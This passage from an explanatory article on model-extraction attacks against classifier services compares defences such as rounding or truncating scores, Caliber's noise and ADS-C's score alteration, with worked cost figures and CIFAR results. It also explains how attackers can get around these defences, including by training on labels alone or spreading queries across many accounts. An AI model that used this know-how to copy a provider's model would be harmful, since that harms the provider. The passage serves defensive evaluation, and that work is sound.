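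If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of a difference is $0.6\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.4 points. The 1.5-point difference between the two restrictions under the best attack is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The plain attacker's 0.8-point loss from two-decimal scores is only about twice the standard error.

To find the query cost of a 74% copy, the provider assumes that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries between the tested budgets:

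| Setting | Queries for 74% accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 20,000 | $40 |
| Top-3 | 26,000 | $52 |
| Two decimals | 35,000 | $70 |
| Labels only | 80,000 | $160 |

Neither restriction comes near a million queries, and neither does withholding the scores altogether. The provider could also limit each account to 20,000 queries. With two decimals, a copy made from one account would then reach at most 71.5%, but an attacker could get around the limit by opening a second account. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that campaigns to copy its language models used about 24,000 accounts.

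Suppose ranking the settings by agreement gives the same order, and replaying a month of answers shows that rounding to two decimals would change 0.3% of customers' automated decisions, while returning only the top three scores would change none. Rounding would then be the stronger of the two settings and do little harm to customers, but it would add only $30 to the price of a copy, so the provider could reasonably decide to keep full scores.

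### Results that should arouse suspicion

In the example, a provider who ran only the plain attack would have chosen the wrong setting. Testing with one weak attack can mislead far more than that. *QUEEN* tested its own defence, which deliberately falsifies some scores, on CIFAR10. An attacker who trained directly on the defended answers got a surrogate with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. An attacker who used only the labels reached 81.17%, and the strongest attack reached 84.24%, against 87.42% with no defence. A share of the gap above 1 is the warning sign here.

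The result with full scores needs the same scrutiny, because a weak baseline can hide a restriction's effect. With synthetic queries on CIFAR10, *QUEEN* reports 63.51% for the plain attack with full scores and 73.55% with rounded ones. A failed run or a copying error seems a more likely cause of this ten-point gap than a real benefit from rounding. The full-score figure is identical to the label-only one, and a correction method reached 74.41% with full scores, even though it had nothing to correct.

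The same restriction can look strong at one query budget and useless at another. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an attacker copied a classifier of handwritten digits. The copy reached 97% agreement with the original after 300 images when the attacker saw scores, and 96% after 19,200 images when the attacker saw only labels. A provider who tested only the larger number might conclude that withholding scores makes almost no difference, although it multiplied the number of images needed by 64. Testing several budgets shows whether the gap between copies made with and without scores is shrinking, and whether accuracy is still rising at the largest budget.

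A surrogate that starts from random weights when suitable pretrained networks exist will perform well below the target, even if it is trained on full scores. Restricting the scores can then appear to protect a model that a better-equipped attacker could copy easily. Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates trained from scratch did better against a target also trained from scratch than against one with pretrained weights. A provider whose own model started from pretrained weights should therefore test with a surrogate that does too. More queries may not reveal the problem, because the surrogate's accuracy can level off at a low value.

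Comparing settings only at equal query counts doesn't show how many extra queries an attacker needs to make up the difference. In the invented example, returning two decimals sets the best attacker back 2.5 points at 20,000 queries, but 15,000 more queries recover them. The warning sign is that a surrogate trained on restricted scores at one query budget beats one trained on full scores at the next smaller budget, as it does here at 80,000 queries. Needing extra queries can still be an obstacle, though. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that the literature has exaggerated how cost-effective copying is, partly because attacks that synthesise their queries can need so many.

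### Altering the scores on purpose

A provider can return deliberately wrong scores instead of less detailed ones. Caliber, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, adds random noise to the logits returned to accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious, and leaves other customers' answers unaltered. The provider sets a target for how much of the model's accuracy a flagged account should keep, and Caliber calculates the noise from the typical gap between the two highest logits. In tests on image classifiers, the resulting accuracy was usually within about 1% of the target.

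Wang and colleagues prove that if the service draws fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$ for every query, no method of estimating an input's noise-free scores from $M$ answers can guarantee a mean squared error below $\sigma^2/M$ per logit. Guaranteeing an error of a quarter of the noise variance thus takes at least four queries. The proof doesn't give a minimum number of queries for copying the whole model, because an attacker trains on many different inputs and the surrogate averages out some of the noise across them.

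The table shows how much it averaged out on CIFAR100 when the attacker had 25,000 images from the same collection as the target's training data. Each column after the first covers a different share of accuracy that flagged accounts keep.

| Model | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, as flagged accounts see it | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Surrogate, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
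| Surrogate, ResNet-110 | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Surrogate, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

At the strongest setting, the service's accuracy for flagged accounts fell by 16.8 points and the surrogates' by 8.6 to 10.8, which left every surrogate more accurate than the service those accounts received. An honest customer whom the detector flags by mistake therefore loses more accuracy than an attacker does. Customers who use all the scores also notice the noise at milder settings than customers who read only the label.

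Caliber can nevertheless hinder copying when rounding and truncation can't, because its noise also changes many of the labels. In this setup, a surrogate trained on labels alone, without noise, reached 60.5% accuracy, the same as one trained on full scores in a comparable run, so restricting the scores would not have helped the provider. When the service returned only Caliber's noisy labels, the surrogate reached 44.9%, or 56.0% if the attacker queried each image 64 times and took the most common label.

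Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, ADS-C, published in July 2026, never changes the top class. The provider trains a small stand-in for the attacker's surrogate and uses it to estimate, for each input, raising which classes' scores would do the most harm. ADS-C then alters the scores in that direction as far as it can while keeping the top class's logit at least 0.05 ahead. If that logit leads a rival's by 2.05 and each unit of alteration strength closes the gap by 4, the strength can be at most (2.05 − 0.05)/4 = 0.5.

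At the strongest setting in the main tests, an attacker who trained on the altered scores lost a lot:

| Target | Unaltered scores | ADS-C scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | not given |

Agreement fell from 49% to 31% on CIFAR100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR10. But ADS-C doesn't change the labels, and on both CIFAR targets, training on labels alone gave about as good a surrogate as training on unaltered scores. An attacker who knew about the defence could have used the labels and would have lost almost nothing. The attack was also fairly weak. Even with unaltered scores, the small surrogates were 24 points less accurate than the target on CIFAR100 and 32 points less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet.

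ADS-C greatly harms customers who rely on the scores, though not those who read only the label. Ullah and Khojasteh measure the change in scores as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/\hat p_i)$, and report 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR100 at the setting they recommend. If the true top score is almost 1, a divergence of 0.8 means the service returns about 0.45. The bank with the fraud threshold of 0.985 would miss most of its fraud. Returning only labels would mislead no one and would protect the model equally well against an attacker who ignores the scores.

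The provider has to return some wrong labels to hold attackers below the label-only result. Ullah and Khojasteh tested a version that drops the limit on a randomly chosen 10% of inputs. On CIFAR100, this lowered the label-only surrogate from 47.0% to 38.5% and reduced accuracy for every customer by 6.4 points.
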